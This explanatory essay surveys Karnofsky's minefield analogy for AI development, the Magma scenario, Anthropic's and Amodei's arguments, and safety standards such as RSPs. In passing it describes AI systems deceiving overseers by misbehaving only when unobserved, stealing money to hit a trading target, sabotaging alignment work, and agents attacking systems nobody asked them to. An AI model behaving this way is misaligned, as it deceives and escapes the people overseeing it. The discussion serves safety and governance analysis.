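# Racing through a minefield: the argument over cautious and incautious AI developers

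## What the minefield picture says and where it came from

The minefield picture is an analogy for the position of companies and governments that are building very powerful artificial intelligence, or may soon be able to. Several runners are racing across a minefield. Anyone who moves too quickly can set off a mine, and one mine is big enough to endanger them all. Holden Karnofsky introduced the analogy in *Racing through a minefield*, published on his blog, Cold Takes, on 22 December 2022. He was asking what a developer who takes the dangers of AI seriously should do when other developers may not. Rushing may cause a disaster, but holding back may only give a less careful developer time to cause one. Karnofsky calls this the deployment problem, the question of how and when to build and release powerful AI when nobody can be sure how safe it is or how close rivals are.

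Karnofsky was then helping to run Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation he had co-founded, now called Coefficient Giving. His colleague Alexander Berger (2024), in *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*, credits him with getting the organisation to put far more weight on avoiding global catastrophes and with increasing its grants from a few million dollars a year to many hundreds of millions. According to the Carnegie Endowment's profile, *Holden Karnofsky*, Open Philanthropy has been one of the largest philanthropic funders of work to reduce AI risk. Karnofsky joined the AI company Anthropic in 2025. TYPE III AUDIO, which publishes recordings of such texts, includes the post in the readings for a course on AI governance.

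Karnofsky had settled most of his terms a year earlier. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, he defined transformative AI as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, as the Industrial Revolution most recently did. He had in mind AI that could do essentially everything people do to advance science and technology, which he called PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement). He reasoned that the scarcity of human minds limits how fast new ideas arrive. Software that could do the thinking could also copy itself and work on making better copies, so discovery might speed up enormously. In 2021 he estimated a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and about a 50% chance by 2060.

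Misaligned AI is AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend. Karnofsky traces the possibility to the way engineers build modern systems. Instead of writing out instructions, they let a network of artificial neurons attempt a task many times and adjust its connections slightly after each attempt to make success more likely. AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go, learned this way by playing against itself. Nobody can look inside it and find a rule such as "control the centre of the board", because it is mostly a vast set of numbers. A system that learned to do science by the same method might pick up aims that nobody chose. Karnofsky imagines one that receives a positive training signal whenever its work happens to give it control of more electric power, and that ends up aiming for electric power directly. Its makers might not notice this until the system had become quite powerful.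 He compares this with human evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes and produced many who care more about status or enjoyment.

### Caution and competition

Karnofsky set out two frames, or ways of seeing the problem, in *How to make the best of the most important century?*, towards the end of the same series of essays. He observed that people who hold one frame often regard the other side's projects as harmful.

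In the caution frame, many of the worst outcomes come from building transformative AI too fast or too carelessly. Karnofsky ranks misaligned AI taking over and pushing aside whatever humans value as the worst outcome. The next worst is what he calls adversarial technological maturity, where AI does what its owners want but rival countries or coalitions, each able to copy its digital workforce without limit, race to outgrow or attack one another. A negotiated settlement between them would be better, and the best outcome would be enough coordination to put off every irreversible step while people work out what future they want. Someone who accepts this ranking will want more trust between the great powers and will want governments and investors to stop pouring money into AI research.

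The competition frame focuses on who develops transformative AI first. If one country does so before the others, its government may make many of the crucial decisions about the technologies that follow, and the heads of the leading laboratories will have unusual influence over those decisions. It then matters a great deal whether the government is authoritarian and whether the laboratory heads are wise. The resulting advice is to invest more in AI in the countries one trusts and to help the better-run laboratories go faster, which is nearly the opposite of what the caution frame recommends.

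Karnofsky expected most people to drift towards competition, for reasons he thought were poor. Helping the good side beat the bad side stirs people more than helping everybody avoid an impersonal accident, and people are too confident that they know which side is good. Speeding up a favoured laboratory is lucrative and exciting, while slowing down rarely is. The dangers that call for caution are also abstract. People find it easier to fear a hostile government pulling ahead than sloppy system design, and misaligned AI sounds to many people like the plot of a film. He worried that too much emphasis on the competition frame would lead developers to play down misalignment and rush out systems whose behaviour they could not predict.

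He nevertheless put "serious weight on both frames" and said he did not know which mattered more. He thought the answer depended a good deal on how hard it is to build AI that does what its makers intend. People who think this is very hard see haste as the chief danger, while those who think it is easy assume that whoever builds the AI first will be able to use it, so they care most about who that is. Specialists disagreed widely when he wrote. In an informal survey he cited, sent to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, some respondents thought there was less than a 5% chance that alignment failures would drastically worsen the future, and others thought the chance was more than 95%.

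In 2021 Karnofsky noted that the two frames can overlap. Someone who cares most about caution might still want to move fast now, so that one country gains enough of a lead in AI to take its time later. He offered this only as an example of how the dichotomy simplifies things. By the end of 2022 his main picture had become a version of this idea, with cautious developers in place of the one country.

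### The Magma scenario

Advice about AI kept getting stuck on the question of when transformative AI would arrive and what the world would look like by then. In 2022 Karnofsky proposed assuming that it would arrive soon, through roughly the methods then in use, in a world otherwise similar to the present one, and asking what the people involved should do. He called this nearcasting, after the election "nowcasts" that estimate who would win a vote held today. He did not present the scenario as his forecast. He argued that if AI arrives early, there will be little time to think, so thinking about that case in advance is worth more. He also expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects with hindsight.

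Karnofsky's nearcast concerns a large AI company called Magma, a name taken from a scenario by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Magma's leaders have good reason to believe that they can develop transformative AI within a year. They would do this by broadening existing training methods, repeatedly giving the system a wide range of tasks and something like a thumbs up when people approve of the result or a thumbs down when they do not. Karnofsky assumes that Magma can delay a system by six months to two years for the sake of safety, without much chance that a competitor will release something comparable in the meantime. Magma might have this extra time because it has better funding, algorithms and staff, or because its close competitors are about as careful as it is.

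The size of Magma's lead matters a lot. If rivals were a week behind, any precaution that took longer than a week would let them release first, leaving Magma almost nothing to decide, while if they were twenty years behind, it could take all the care it liked. Karnofsky chose a range in which Magma has time for some precautions but can't delay indefinitely. He pointed out that the range means only that nobody else is likely to match Magma's *first* transformative systems within that period, and Magma can try to stay ahead by improving them.

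Karnofsky names two risks that Magma faces. Action risk is the risk that Magma's own system causes an existential catastrophe. The company might train an extremely capable system, use it to make money or cure cancer, and discover too late that the system has aims of its own and a way to act on them. Inaction risk is the risk that follows from declining to build. If Magma's leaders hold back to avoid causing a catastrophe, Karnofsky writes, they should worry that somebody else will build such a system. That system would pose a similar risk and arguably a greater one, since a developer willing to go ahead where Magma would not may well be less careful.

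From this he concludes that Magma should lower the odds that less cautious actors cause a catastrophe by deploying misaligned AI. It should also avoid causing one itself. Magma could achieve the second goal by shutting down. The first gives it a reason to keep building AI, but only if its presence makes other people's systems less dangerous.

Karnofsky divides the scenario into three phases with fuzzy borders. In the first, Magma has no system that is both transformative and reliably aligned, and it uses its slack to try to make one while guarding its secrets and looking for deals with competitors. The second phase begins when it succeeds. Other developers could still deploy something dangerous, so Magma uses its own systems to reduce that threat, with the help of an imagined international agency that monitors AI projects. In the third phase, the risk of misaligned AI has become very low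 everywhere, and the remaining danger comes from people, some of whom may use obedient AI to seize power. Karnofsky dislikes the more familiar version, in which somebody "solves" alignment and the second phase starts, because measures that work on one system may stop working on a more capable one. He expects a series of alignment problems at different levels of capability.

The second phase might go badly even if Magma does everything well. Karnofsky allows that if attack turns out to be much easier than defence, dangerous systems might do catastrophic damage when safe systems have several times the resources behind them. Incautious developers might also invest more and pull ahead. If either happens, he thinks governments may have to suppress dangerous AI projects around the world, with credible threats of military force if nothing milder works.

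### Three premises and two kinds of runner

The December post is a shorter version of this reasoning for general readers, with the minefield replacing Magma. Karnofsky reuses three premises from his earlier writing without arguing for them again.

The first is that transformative AI may come soon, by which he means some time this century. The second, misalignment risk, is that there is a significant chance such systems end up with aims that lead them to defeat humanity, and that preventing this could take a lot of extra effort. The third, which he calls ambiguity, is that it could be hard to tell whether a given system is dangerously misaligned.

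Ambiguity about whether an AI system is safe does most to shape the minefield picture. When engineers train a system out of the bad behaviour they catch, they may also train it to misbehave only where they will not catch it. Karnofsky's *AI safety seems hard to measure* divides the difficulty into four problems. The first is named after Lance Armstrong, the cyclist who seemed unusually clean because he hid his drug use unusually well. It is similarly difficult to distinguish an intelligent agent that behaves well from one that merely appears to. The second is named after King Lear, who had to judge his daughters while he still held the throne. Good conduct under supervision is poor evidence of conduct in power, and nobody can run a clean test of a situation in which AI could take control. The third is named after laboratory mice. Researchers cannot learn much about deception from systems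 too weak to deceive people, just as they can learn only so much about human medicine from mice. The fourth is that if AI goes far beyond human ability, people will be roughly in the position of planning for first contact with extraterrestrials.

Karnofsky illustrated the consequences in a sequel, *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*. In his story, AI companies notice alarming incidents, such as a system that steals money to meet a target for trading profits, and train their systems not to do such things. One employee points to a chart on which the incidents fall almost to nothing as the systems grow more powerful, and takes it as proof that the training works. A colleague answers that the chart would look the same if the systems were getting cleverer and more patient about not being caught. The first employee is mostly worried about competitors who might get to market sooner. Karnofsky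 says he means the story to help people visualise the danger, not to prove it. It does show why more testing might not settle an argument inside a company about whether to go on.

He expects powerful AI to offer such opportunities for money and power that many people will want to race ahead, perhaps even some who believe racing is risky for the world.

Karnofsky divides the actors (companies, government projects and anyone else with an important role in building or deploying powerful AI) into the cautious, who take misalignment risk very seriously, and the incautious, who do not. He admits that this is a simplification. He hopes that at any given time the cautious actors *collectively* have the power to contain the incautious ones, either by stopping them from deploying misaligned AI or by stopping that AI from causing a catastrophe. This is less demanding than requiring one careful company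 to win, because several careful actors could share the work, and it would not matter if one lost its lead as long as the others could cover for it. It is stricter in another way, because the cautious actors must keep this power continuously.

Karnofsky thinks that containment will probably require powerful AI. If cautious developers don't build it at all, incautious ones will likely end up with the stronger systems, and the cautious will be unable to stop them. His warning about AI is therefore also a reason for cautious developers to build it. They must move fast enough that other people's systems cannot overpower them, but slowly enough that they do not cause the disaster themselves.

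On Karnofsky's field, all the runners share the penalty for one runner's haste, whereas a sprinter who starts too fast in an ordinary race and pulls a muscle leaves the other runners no worse off. A careful runner in the minefield therefore has reason to care how the others run, and a runner who drops out is still on the field when a mine goes off. The mines are also hidden, so a runner who has sprinted a long way unharmed may have found a safe route or may have been lucky, and no one can tell which from the distance covered.

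Writers on AI had already described how a race can discourage caution. The report *Racing to the precipice* contains a simple mathematical model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and all have the same incentive to skimp on safety to finish first. The danger in the model can grow with the number of teams, the enmity between them and, more surprisingly, how much they know about each other. Karnofsky adds a difference in temperament between cautious and incautious developers, and the idea that it matters which kind is in front.

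### What the cautious should do

Most of the December post concerns the actions open to cautious actors. Karnofsky groups them under six heads, and gives each its place on the minefield:

- Alignment, or charting a safe path: technical work to make misaligned AI less likely.
- Threat assessment, or alerting others to the mines: measuring how dangerous AI systems are and demonstrating it to other developers.
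- Avoiding races, so that everyone can tread more carefully: agreements between developers, up to and including mergers.
- Selective information sharing, so that the incautious do not catch up: spreading safety techniques widely while keeping dangerous knowledge close.
- Global monitoring, or noticing people who are about to step on a mine: state-led efforts to find dangerous projects and stop them.
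- Defensive deployment, or staying ahead: releasing powerful systems promptly once they are safe, because they can help protect the world from unsafe ones.

Karnofsky describes alignment work as charting a safe path through the minefield. He originally wrote about removing mines, and an early reader, Ted Sanders, suggested the change. The new phrase suits the rest of the argument because a charted path protects only those who have the chart and follow it, whereas removing the mines would make the ground safe for everyone who came later. That is why Karnofsky lists five more activities after alignment.

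He sketches three approaches to the charting. Developers could start with limited systems that lack the ambitious aims that lead to danger, and use those for safety research. They could have some AI systems supervise and criticise others, taking care that the systems cannot band together. They could also try to read a system's internal workings directly, which he calls digital neuroscience, instead of relying on its outward behaviour. Threat assessment needs similar tools, and he wants it to be able to detect low danger as well as high. Evidence of low danger would let cautious actors go ahead more decisively, which he would welcome because it would make them more likely to lead.

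The advice is that developers should tell the world about the risks and about safety methods that work, but guard some other information. News of an impressive new ability may spur incautious developers to race harder, and a thief needs little more than an AI model's weights, the long list of numbers that training produces, to run a copy of it. Karnofsky thought that keeping weights safe from a state's hackers could be extremely difficult and require far more security than a commercial project would normally aim for.

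Karnofsky says something similar about nearly every item. A company has commercial reasons to make its AI safe enough to sell, but he warns that making it robustly safe may take much more effort, and a different kind of effort. A firm with good intentions and an active ethics board could still make its AI only safe enough to sell. Markets also do not naturally produce agreements to avoid a race, and competitors who tried to make one would have to be careful of antitrust law. He therefore thinks that how well the minefield is handled could vary a great deal, depending on what particular decision-makers choose.

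He argues that the danger would remain even if the technical problem turned out to be fairly easy. If a project could make its powerful system safe with only about 10% more effort than a dangerous one would take, he writes, the situation would still look "pretty nerve-wracking", because so many different players might try to build systems without putting in the extra 10%. He offers no calculation, but an invented example illustrates the point. Suppose twenty developers each have a 95% chance of making the extra effort, and their choices are independent. The chance that all twenty make it is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 36%. Independence is a crude assumption, since real developers watch and copy one another, and a law that bound everyone would change the result altogether. Still, even an easy precaution protects the field only if almost every developer takes it, or if those who take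 it can contain those who do not.

### Karnofsky's own caveats

Karnofsky added several caveats, some of them in footnotes, that count against reading the minefield as a simple rule that careful developers should hurry.

Karnofsky writes in a footnote that, in principle, a developer should deploy a system when the risks of not deploying it are greater than the risks of deploying it. He says only that making this comparison "seems hard". The developer can measure neither risk, because the premise of ambiguity makes it hard to know how safe its own system is, and other developers have every reason to keep secret how dangerous and how imminent theirs are. With so little evidence, self-interest will influence the decision, and Karnofsky warns that it will be easy to lean towards "My systems are safer than others'; I should go for it."

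He had given the same warning in the Magma scenario, where he allowed that Magma might conceivably have to accept a real risk of deploying catastrophically misaligned AI because others were about to deploy something worse. He called this "a true last resort" and asked for a high bar, because any actor may be biased towards thinking the world is better off if it acts first. One of his objections to the competition frame in 2021 was that people are overconfident about who the good guys are. In the minefield picture the good guys are the cautious actors, and the developers themselves do much of the judging about who is cautious.

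When Karnofsky recommended that Magma share sensitive findings only with developers who were cautious enough, he acknowledged that he was leaving open how anyone would determine which developers those were. His own example of a harmful race shows how much this matters. Company A is close to building very powerful AI and would love to go slowly, but it fears that Company B will get there first and be less careful. Company B is in the same position with regard to Company A. By Karnofsky's definition, there may be no incautious actor here, yet each company has classed the other as incautious and so has a sincere, safety-minded reason to speed up. He hoped that the two might strike a deal, and regarded it as a shame if they did not.

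Karnofsky also wrote that it could be crucial whether key decision-makers understand the case for misalignment risk and would accept a smaller chance of coming first if that made a good outcome for everyone more likely. This fits awkwardly with the language of winning, and ordinary companies are poorly set up for it. Shareholders might sue a standard corporation for holding back a profitable system that posed a risk of global catastrophe. The executives making the final decision may be thinking mainly of their duties to shareholders, or may not know what is at stake. Karnofsky wanted AI companies to start immediately on forms of governance that could make such decisions, and to practise on lesser ones, such as whether to publish research. As of December 2022, he thought the world was "very far" from having decision-makers who understood the risks and were prepared to act on them.

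## The case for careful developers staying at the frontier

The case for careful developers building powerful AI starts from Karnofsky's claim that if they hold back, incautious ones will have the stronger systems. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put the premise more bluntly in January 2026, writing in *The Adolescence of Technology* that "if one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." He applies the same reasoning to countries, arguing that authoritarian states would keep going even if every company in the democracies agreed to stop, and he sees no way to persuade them otherwise. By this reasoning, a partial slowdown could be worse than none if it held back only the developers who worry about the risks.

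The argument so far shows only that staying out has a drawback. The case for staying at the frontier, among the companies building the most capable AI, also depends on a careful developer doing some good there. Karnofsky discussed what that good might be in a July 2023 interview for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Wiblin and Harris's *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (2023). He counted a successful and careful AI company among four things that could reduce the risk, alongside alignment research, safety standards with monitoring, and information security. He also reminded listeners that he is married to Anthropic's president and told them to take his view for what it was worth.

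### What a careful developer could do

Some safety research needs the strongest models. In *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023), Anthropic called this a major reason for its existence, writing that "we believe it's necessary to do safety research on 'frontier' AI systems". It expected many of the most serious problems to appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods also work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which engineers train a model to follow a written set of principles. Because the worry is about future models, researchers have to watch how problems and remedies change as models grow. Anthropic added in a footnote that renting access to somebody else's model would not be enough, because a company can study a model's internals and alter its training only if it develops the model itself. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave US senators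 the same reason for building frontier models in almost the same words.

Amodei (2026) returned to this point in September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that slowing AI down made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach anyone much about alignment. He compared doing alignment research on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, and he thinks today's models are far more useful. His argument is close to Karnofsky's point about laboratory mice, and it is a good reason for safety researchers to work on the strongest models, though a weaker reason for them to found another company. In the same essay, Amodei asks every frontier company to give outside evaluators access much like an employee's. If companies agreed, some of the research could take place inside existing firms.

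A careful developer might also produce evidence of danger that other people would believe. In 2023 Anthropic described a pessimistic scenario in which nobody can control an AI system that is broadly more capable than people. The company said its job would then be to collect as much evidence of this as it could and warn the world's institutions, so that they could prevent anyone from building such systems. Anthropic thought this evidence could come only from large models.

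Amodei believes something of the kind happened in 2026. For years, he writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, people who expected AI to become dangerous could not persuade most policymakers, who saw it as more like the latest consumer app. Then Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed how much of a threat such models could pose to computer security. Until then, Anthropic had mostly asked for transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety tests and report serious incidents. In June 2026 Amodei called for rules modelled on aviation safety, under which the largest models would have to be independently tested for four kinds of danger and the government could block their release. He says many policymakers have become more willing to act.

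However, a model that alarms governments will also impress competitors. Karnofsky warned in 2023 that when people hear hype about AI, they readily learn that it is powerful and conclude that people like them should build it. The evidence may also come late. Anthropic conceded that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until someone builds very powerful AI.

Karnofsky expected a successful, careful company to have a good deal of influence over AI regulation and public opinion about AI. It could also fund safety research from its revenue and train people who would go on to matter in the field. Amodei calls the effect on other companies the "race to the top", and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) explains how he thinks it works. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to say so to the companies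 they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes exert the same pressure.

Amodei's evidence for this is his own experience of hiring, and the mechanism can only spread practices that help a company attract people. He had described one that might not, which is Anthropic's use of filters to block its models from helping to make biological weapons. On some models, these filters account for close to 5% of the cost of answering users. Some competitors have filters too, but nothing obliges those companies to keep them, and each could save money by dropping them. Amodei concluded that voluntary action by one company cannot solve a problem like this, and that governments may have to step in.

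### Defensive deployment and time

Defensive deployment, or using safe systems to guard against unsafe ones, is the mechanism drawn most directly from the minefield picture. Karnofsky described in detail how Magma could do this. Its AI could look for security holes that a hostile system would exploit, and patch them through government programmes or ordinary commercial software. It could also search the data available to Magma for signs of a misaligned system at work. Selling safe AI for everyday purposes would help too, by making it harder for the makers of unsafe systems to earn money. An international agency could use Magma's systems to check compliance with an agreement on AI, and countries that refused inspection might be denied Magma's products.

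Magma's AI could also help to align its successor. Karnofsky told Wiblin that once AI reaches roughly human ability, a developer could set huge numbers of copies to work on alignment and get the equivalent of thousands of years of human research in a few months. He said he hated the idea in some ways, because it puts off the problem until the world is at its most chaotic. Wiblin remarked that it amounts to asking agents nobody trusts to make themselves trustworthy. Karnofsky still thought it might work, as long as the systems could not yet sabotage the research or did not want to. He cares who gets such systems first in large part because a careful company might use them on safety, while another might use them to design faster algorithms or make a lucrative product.

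Amodei gives two reasons for doubting that good AI can always keep bad AI in check. Companies train their models by similar methods, so the same flaw might turn up in all of them. And where attack is much easier than defence, a few misaligned copies could do great damage despite the others. He has some hope for defence in computer security if people invest enough in it, but much less in biology, where a pathogen spreads by itself while defenders have to organise detection, vaccines and treatment for enormous numbers of people. Defensive deployment might therefore protect a bank's computers quite well but do little against an epidemic.

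A developer that is ahead also has room to slow down. Anthropic says that it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research, and began to deploy Claude once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. In January 2026 Amodei proposed a similar strategy for democracies. They would deny authoritarian states advanced chips and the machines that make them, gain a few years at most, and use that time to build AI more carefully. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei has since disclosed a delay in training at Anthropic.

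Theft could quickly erase a careful developer's lead. Karnofsky thought that building good enough security might easily take years, so he wanted companies to start early and to experiment with more exotic protections than they yet needed.

### The tightrope

A company that falls far behind can do very little of this. A careful developer therefore has to raise money, hire good people and keep building cutting-edge AI, and much of what helps it do so also speeds up the race. In *What AI companies can do today to help*, published on Cold Takes in February 2023, Karnofsky compared this to walking a tightrope. Most of the post is about caution, and he wrote little about how to succeed because he expected companies to focus on that without his advice.

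Karnofsky wanted AI companies to avoid hype. "The fewer flashy demos and breakthrough papers a lab is putting out, the better," he wrote, while admitting that companies need some of these to attract staff and investors. He thought transformative AI might be less than ten years away, and alignment research, safety standards and strong security all seemed to him to be at a very early stage. He considered arguments for going faster. The balance of power between countries might get worse with time, and because computers will be more plentiful later, AI that arrives late could spread more abruptly. He also thought that helping a particular company succeed was a valid reason to consider accepting some general acceleration. He said his opposition to hype and acceleration was his best guess and not clear-cut.

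He also advised companies to prepare for decisions that would cost them money. A company can register as a public benefit corporation, which gives its directors more freedom to put society ahead of shareholders, or place itself under the control of a nonprofit. It can hire people and choose investors who would accept a decision not to release a profitable but dangerous system. Its leaders can decide in advance when they would stop training more powerful models, whom they would tell if they had built something dangerous, and what they would do first with AI that could do most human work. He favoured commitments on these questions but thought they should generally not be binding, because nobody can predict the circumstances in enough detail.

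When an AI company says that a decision is for the good of humanity, Karnofsky often asks himself whether it "could be justified by just wanting to commercialize successfully". Building frontier models plainly could be, because any ambitious AI company would do the same. The argument for building them may still be sound, but a company cannot show that it is careful by acting on that argument, only by making choices that require it to give something up.

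Karnofsky also told Wiblin that an AI company could do a lot of harm. When Wiblin suggested "Kill everyone", Karnofsky agreed that this was one example, then gave less drastic ones. A company that cares mainly about profit and winning may be taking the place of one that would have used the same money and talent better. It also leaves everybody else with less time to work out what is going on. Karnofsky did not want to be taken as recommending that people start AI companies, though he thought some people in AI safety were too quick to treat all such companies as bad. He thought the main question was how a company balanced risk to society against its own success, and he found that balance very hard to judge.

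Two years later he was working at Anthropic. In interviews recorded in July 2025 he argued that the company was successfully walking a "thin line", according to the summary published with Wiblin's recording. He was judging his own employer, and he had disclosed in the 2023 post, before he worked there, that his wife held equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

### How Anthropic's argument differs

Anthropic described the same trade-off in a 2023 statement. The company wrote that it must make every effort to keep its safety research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technologies, but it also feared that excessive caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying systems far behind the frontier.

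Anthropic said little about incautious rivals, though. It mentioned races that might lead companies or countries to deploy untrustworthy AI, but it did not say that it had to stay ahead of reckless developers or contain them. It wanted frontier models so that it could learn from them and have something to show the world. It also stated more plainly than Karnofsky that building should end if safety turns out to be essentially unsolvable. The signs of this could be sudden and hard to spot, so the company said it should always assume that safety might be unsolvable until it had good evidence otherwise.

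Andy Matuschak, in *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, a page of his public notes, found Anthropic's statement unpersuasive. He complained that it does not discuss the strong incentives for its founders, funders and employees to go faster, or explain how Anthropic's actions would affect other laboratories. The first complaint is largely fair. Anthropic said that its concern about the trade-off shapes its governance, hiring and deployment, but it did not explain why these would withstand the pressure to go faster.

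Amodei's race to the top responds to the second complaint. He explicitly distinguishes it from rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI, an idea close to a common reading of the minefield. To influence other companies, he relies mostly on example and market pressure. For countries, he proposes something much more like Karnofsky's containment, in which democracies must stay ahead. Karnofsky worried in 2021 that framing AI as a competition would crowd out caution in just this way, although Amodei does want the democracies to use their lead to go more slowly.

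Amodei also counts the benefits people would lose if nobody built AI. He believes it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. Karnofsky's case rests almost entirely on reducing risk, whereas someone who accepts Amodei's could favour building AI even if a careful company made nobody safer.

Both men's arguments depend on careful work being able to make the danger small. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Amodei replies to such doubts that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

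His view of the right speed changed during 2026. In January he called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, untenable. By September he was writing that developers must improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and because a swarm of AI agents, in an incident involving OpenAI, had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He still opposes a halt, but he wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe and to let outsiders confirm that they have. He thinks anything beyond the first steps will need coordination between companies and then between governments, which brings him closer to Karnofsky's hope for agreements between developers.

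Amodei says his theory of how a careful company could help led to the founding of Anthropic. By May 2021, about nineteen months before Karnofsky published the minefield post, the company had announced that it meant to build more capable and reliable AI and deploy it beneficially. Matuschak quotes that statement in *Anthropic AI*. The quoted line does not mention reckless competitors, and Amodei's account of the theory dates from 2026, so neither proves that the whole argument existed at the start. Karnofsky wrote in 2023 that he could name more than one company that had made a serious effort at each thing he recommended, so his advice partly described what companies were already doing. The 2023 statement from Anthropic does not mention him. The dates suggest parallel development more than borrowing, though Karnofsky's marriage gave him and the company's leaders plenty of chances to exchange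 ideas in private.

### What has to be true

The argument works only if the developer is more careful than its competitors, and stays so when care puts it at a disadvantage. The developer's own opinion is poor evidence of this. In Karnofsky's example, two rival companies each sincerely think the other is the reckless one. Amodei lists AI companies, including by implication his own, among the actors who might misuse AI to seize power, and he worries that neither companies nor governments can safely have full control of AI. The outside evaluators he describes would help here if they could report what they found.

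The case also requires that the careful developer's entry not speed up the others much. Amodei acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field" and that the race to the top works best from the front, so the company's lead gives it influence but also does this harm. He could answer that the effect is small if others would build the technology nearly as fast anyway. But if they are that close behind, the company has only a short lead to use for safety work, so the more its leaders rely on this answer, the less safety work they can promise.

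The developer also has to use its lead. Amodei warns that pacing could become "an empty exercise" if companies waste the time they gain. A company that uses a six-month lead to train its next model has not made anyone safer yet, although it may tell itself that it is saving the time for a more dangerous moment. Karnofsky's advice to Magma makes this easy to believe, because it includes continuing to improve its AI to stay ahead. At some point the company has to stop and do the slower work on safety while its competitors catch up.

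## What the picture asked of safety standards

A developer that stops to work on safety loses ground to those that keep going, so if only careful developers follow a safety rule, careless ones take the lead. That would undermine Karnofsky's hope of containment, which relies on careful developers having the stronger systems. Having no rule is little better, because his Company A and Company B would keep rushing out of distrust for each other. If both had to meet the same standard, both could slow down without losing their place. Karnofsky therefore needed standards that would eventually apply to everyone, and a way to get there that did not put the developers who adopted them voluntarily at too great a disadvantage.

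### From tests to treaties

Karnofsky's December 2022 post proposes that researchers first develop reasonable tests for whether an AI system might be dangerous, and that today's leading companies then promise not to build or deploy anything that is dangerous according to those tests. He cited as a precedent Google's 2018 statement that it would not design AI for weapons. He thought a company would find it hard to go back on such a promise, even if some of its people wanted to. But Google removed the pledge from its published principles in 2025.

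Companies founded later would feel soft pressure to make the same promise, because refusing would put off recruits and investors. Eventually governments would write similar principles into regulation and enforceable treaties, and watch for projects that broke them. Karnofsky pointed out that the United States already looks for signs that other countries are building nuclear weapons, without asking their permission, and can respond with anything from sanctions to cyberwarfare or military attack. It could do the same with AI projects that use huge amounts of computing power and have volunteered nothing about their safety practices. He saw such state action as one of the main hopes if someone seemed about to deploy dangerous AI, even though governments would have to act drastically on limited information.

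In 2023 Karnofsky argued that early safety standards would help even if they looked flimsy. He imagined a crude voluntary standard for any AI that seemed able to copy itself and survive on its own. Its developer could not deploy it, or build anything much more capable, without strong assurances about security and alignment. Outside experts would try to break into the company's systems, and the company would have to explain publicly why it believed the AI was aligned. Companies could game this by choosing a soft auditor, and a company that abandoned the standard would only have to disclose that it had done so. But he thought bad publicity and unhappy employees would make it inconvenient to release a model that nobody could show to be safe, which would give companies a reason to spend more on alignment and make the most of weaker models. He also expected governments to hire the people who had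 designed the tests and to copy their methods.

Karnofsky said there was a serious risk that standards would slow the developers who followed them and let others get ahead. But he argued that less cautious companies might struggle to attract staff and customers, which would slow them down or push them to adopt standards of their own. This is plausible for a company selling to the public, but a secret government project has no customers to lose. To stop such a project, governments would need the treaties and monitoring.

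### An imagined inspector

In the longer version of his argument, Karnofsky assigned the monitoring to a hypothetical International AI Agency, or IAIA, a name inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency. It could be anything from a private nonprofit to a body that governments create by treaty. A nonprofit could inspect only the companies that agreed, whereas an agency with legal backing could require inspections. Ideally, IAIA would know how close every major project was to dangerous AI and what safety testing each had done. It would press careless developers to improve, and might censure them or shut them down.

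Karnofsky mostly pictured IAIA drawing its power from its reputation. It would attract such good people, and argue its recommendations so well, that governments would follow them by default. It might also gain formal powers, such as the US Congress authorising the president in advance to act on its recommendations, and companies that rent out computing power might favour the projects IAIA endorsed. He also speculated that AI chips could have features that let outsiders monitor their use or even switch them off. In an emergency, IAIA could recommend that governments suppress a project by whatever means necessary. He thought this would take some diplomacy because a government that heard how powerful AI was about to become might decide to deploy its own before its rivals did.

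He assumed that Magma and IAIA were both good actors and saw each other that way, and he admitted that this was relatively rosy. In 2022 he thought work towards such an agency should arguably have started already, but it would be a mistake to push for an actual regulator. Nobody had worked out how to monitor AI projects around the world or judge how dangerous a system was. Too few people had both experience of gathering information from several laboratories and the credibility to present it to governments. He expected little good from an agency with formal authority until there was more progress on these problems.

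### Caution near a mine

Karnofsky spent part of 2023 working on the first two steps with METR (then called ARC Evals), a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The result was the responsible scaling policy, or RSP. Anthropic adopted the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) on 19 September, and a week later METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) explained the general idea. In an RSP, a developer states what level of AI capability it can handle safely with its present protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to keep deploying its models or making them more capable until those protections improve.

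Each rule in an RSP has the form "if a model can do X, safeguard Y must be in place." METR gave the example of a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. The developer would need to ensure that no user could get this help and that no thief could steal the weights and remove the restrictions. If it could not prevent misuse, it would have to keep the model from everybody, including its own staff. If it could not prevent theft, it would have to secure the weights as well as it could and stop building such models until its security was good enough. If it met both conditions, it could go on selling the model, which might well be useful for medical research. For some imaginable abilities, such as the potential to cause human extinction, nobody knows what safeguards would be enough, and METR suggested that an RSP might commit the developer to an indefinite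 pause.

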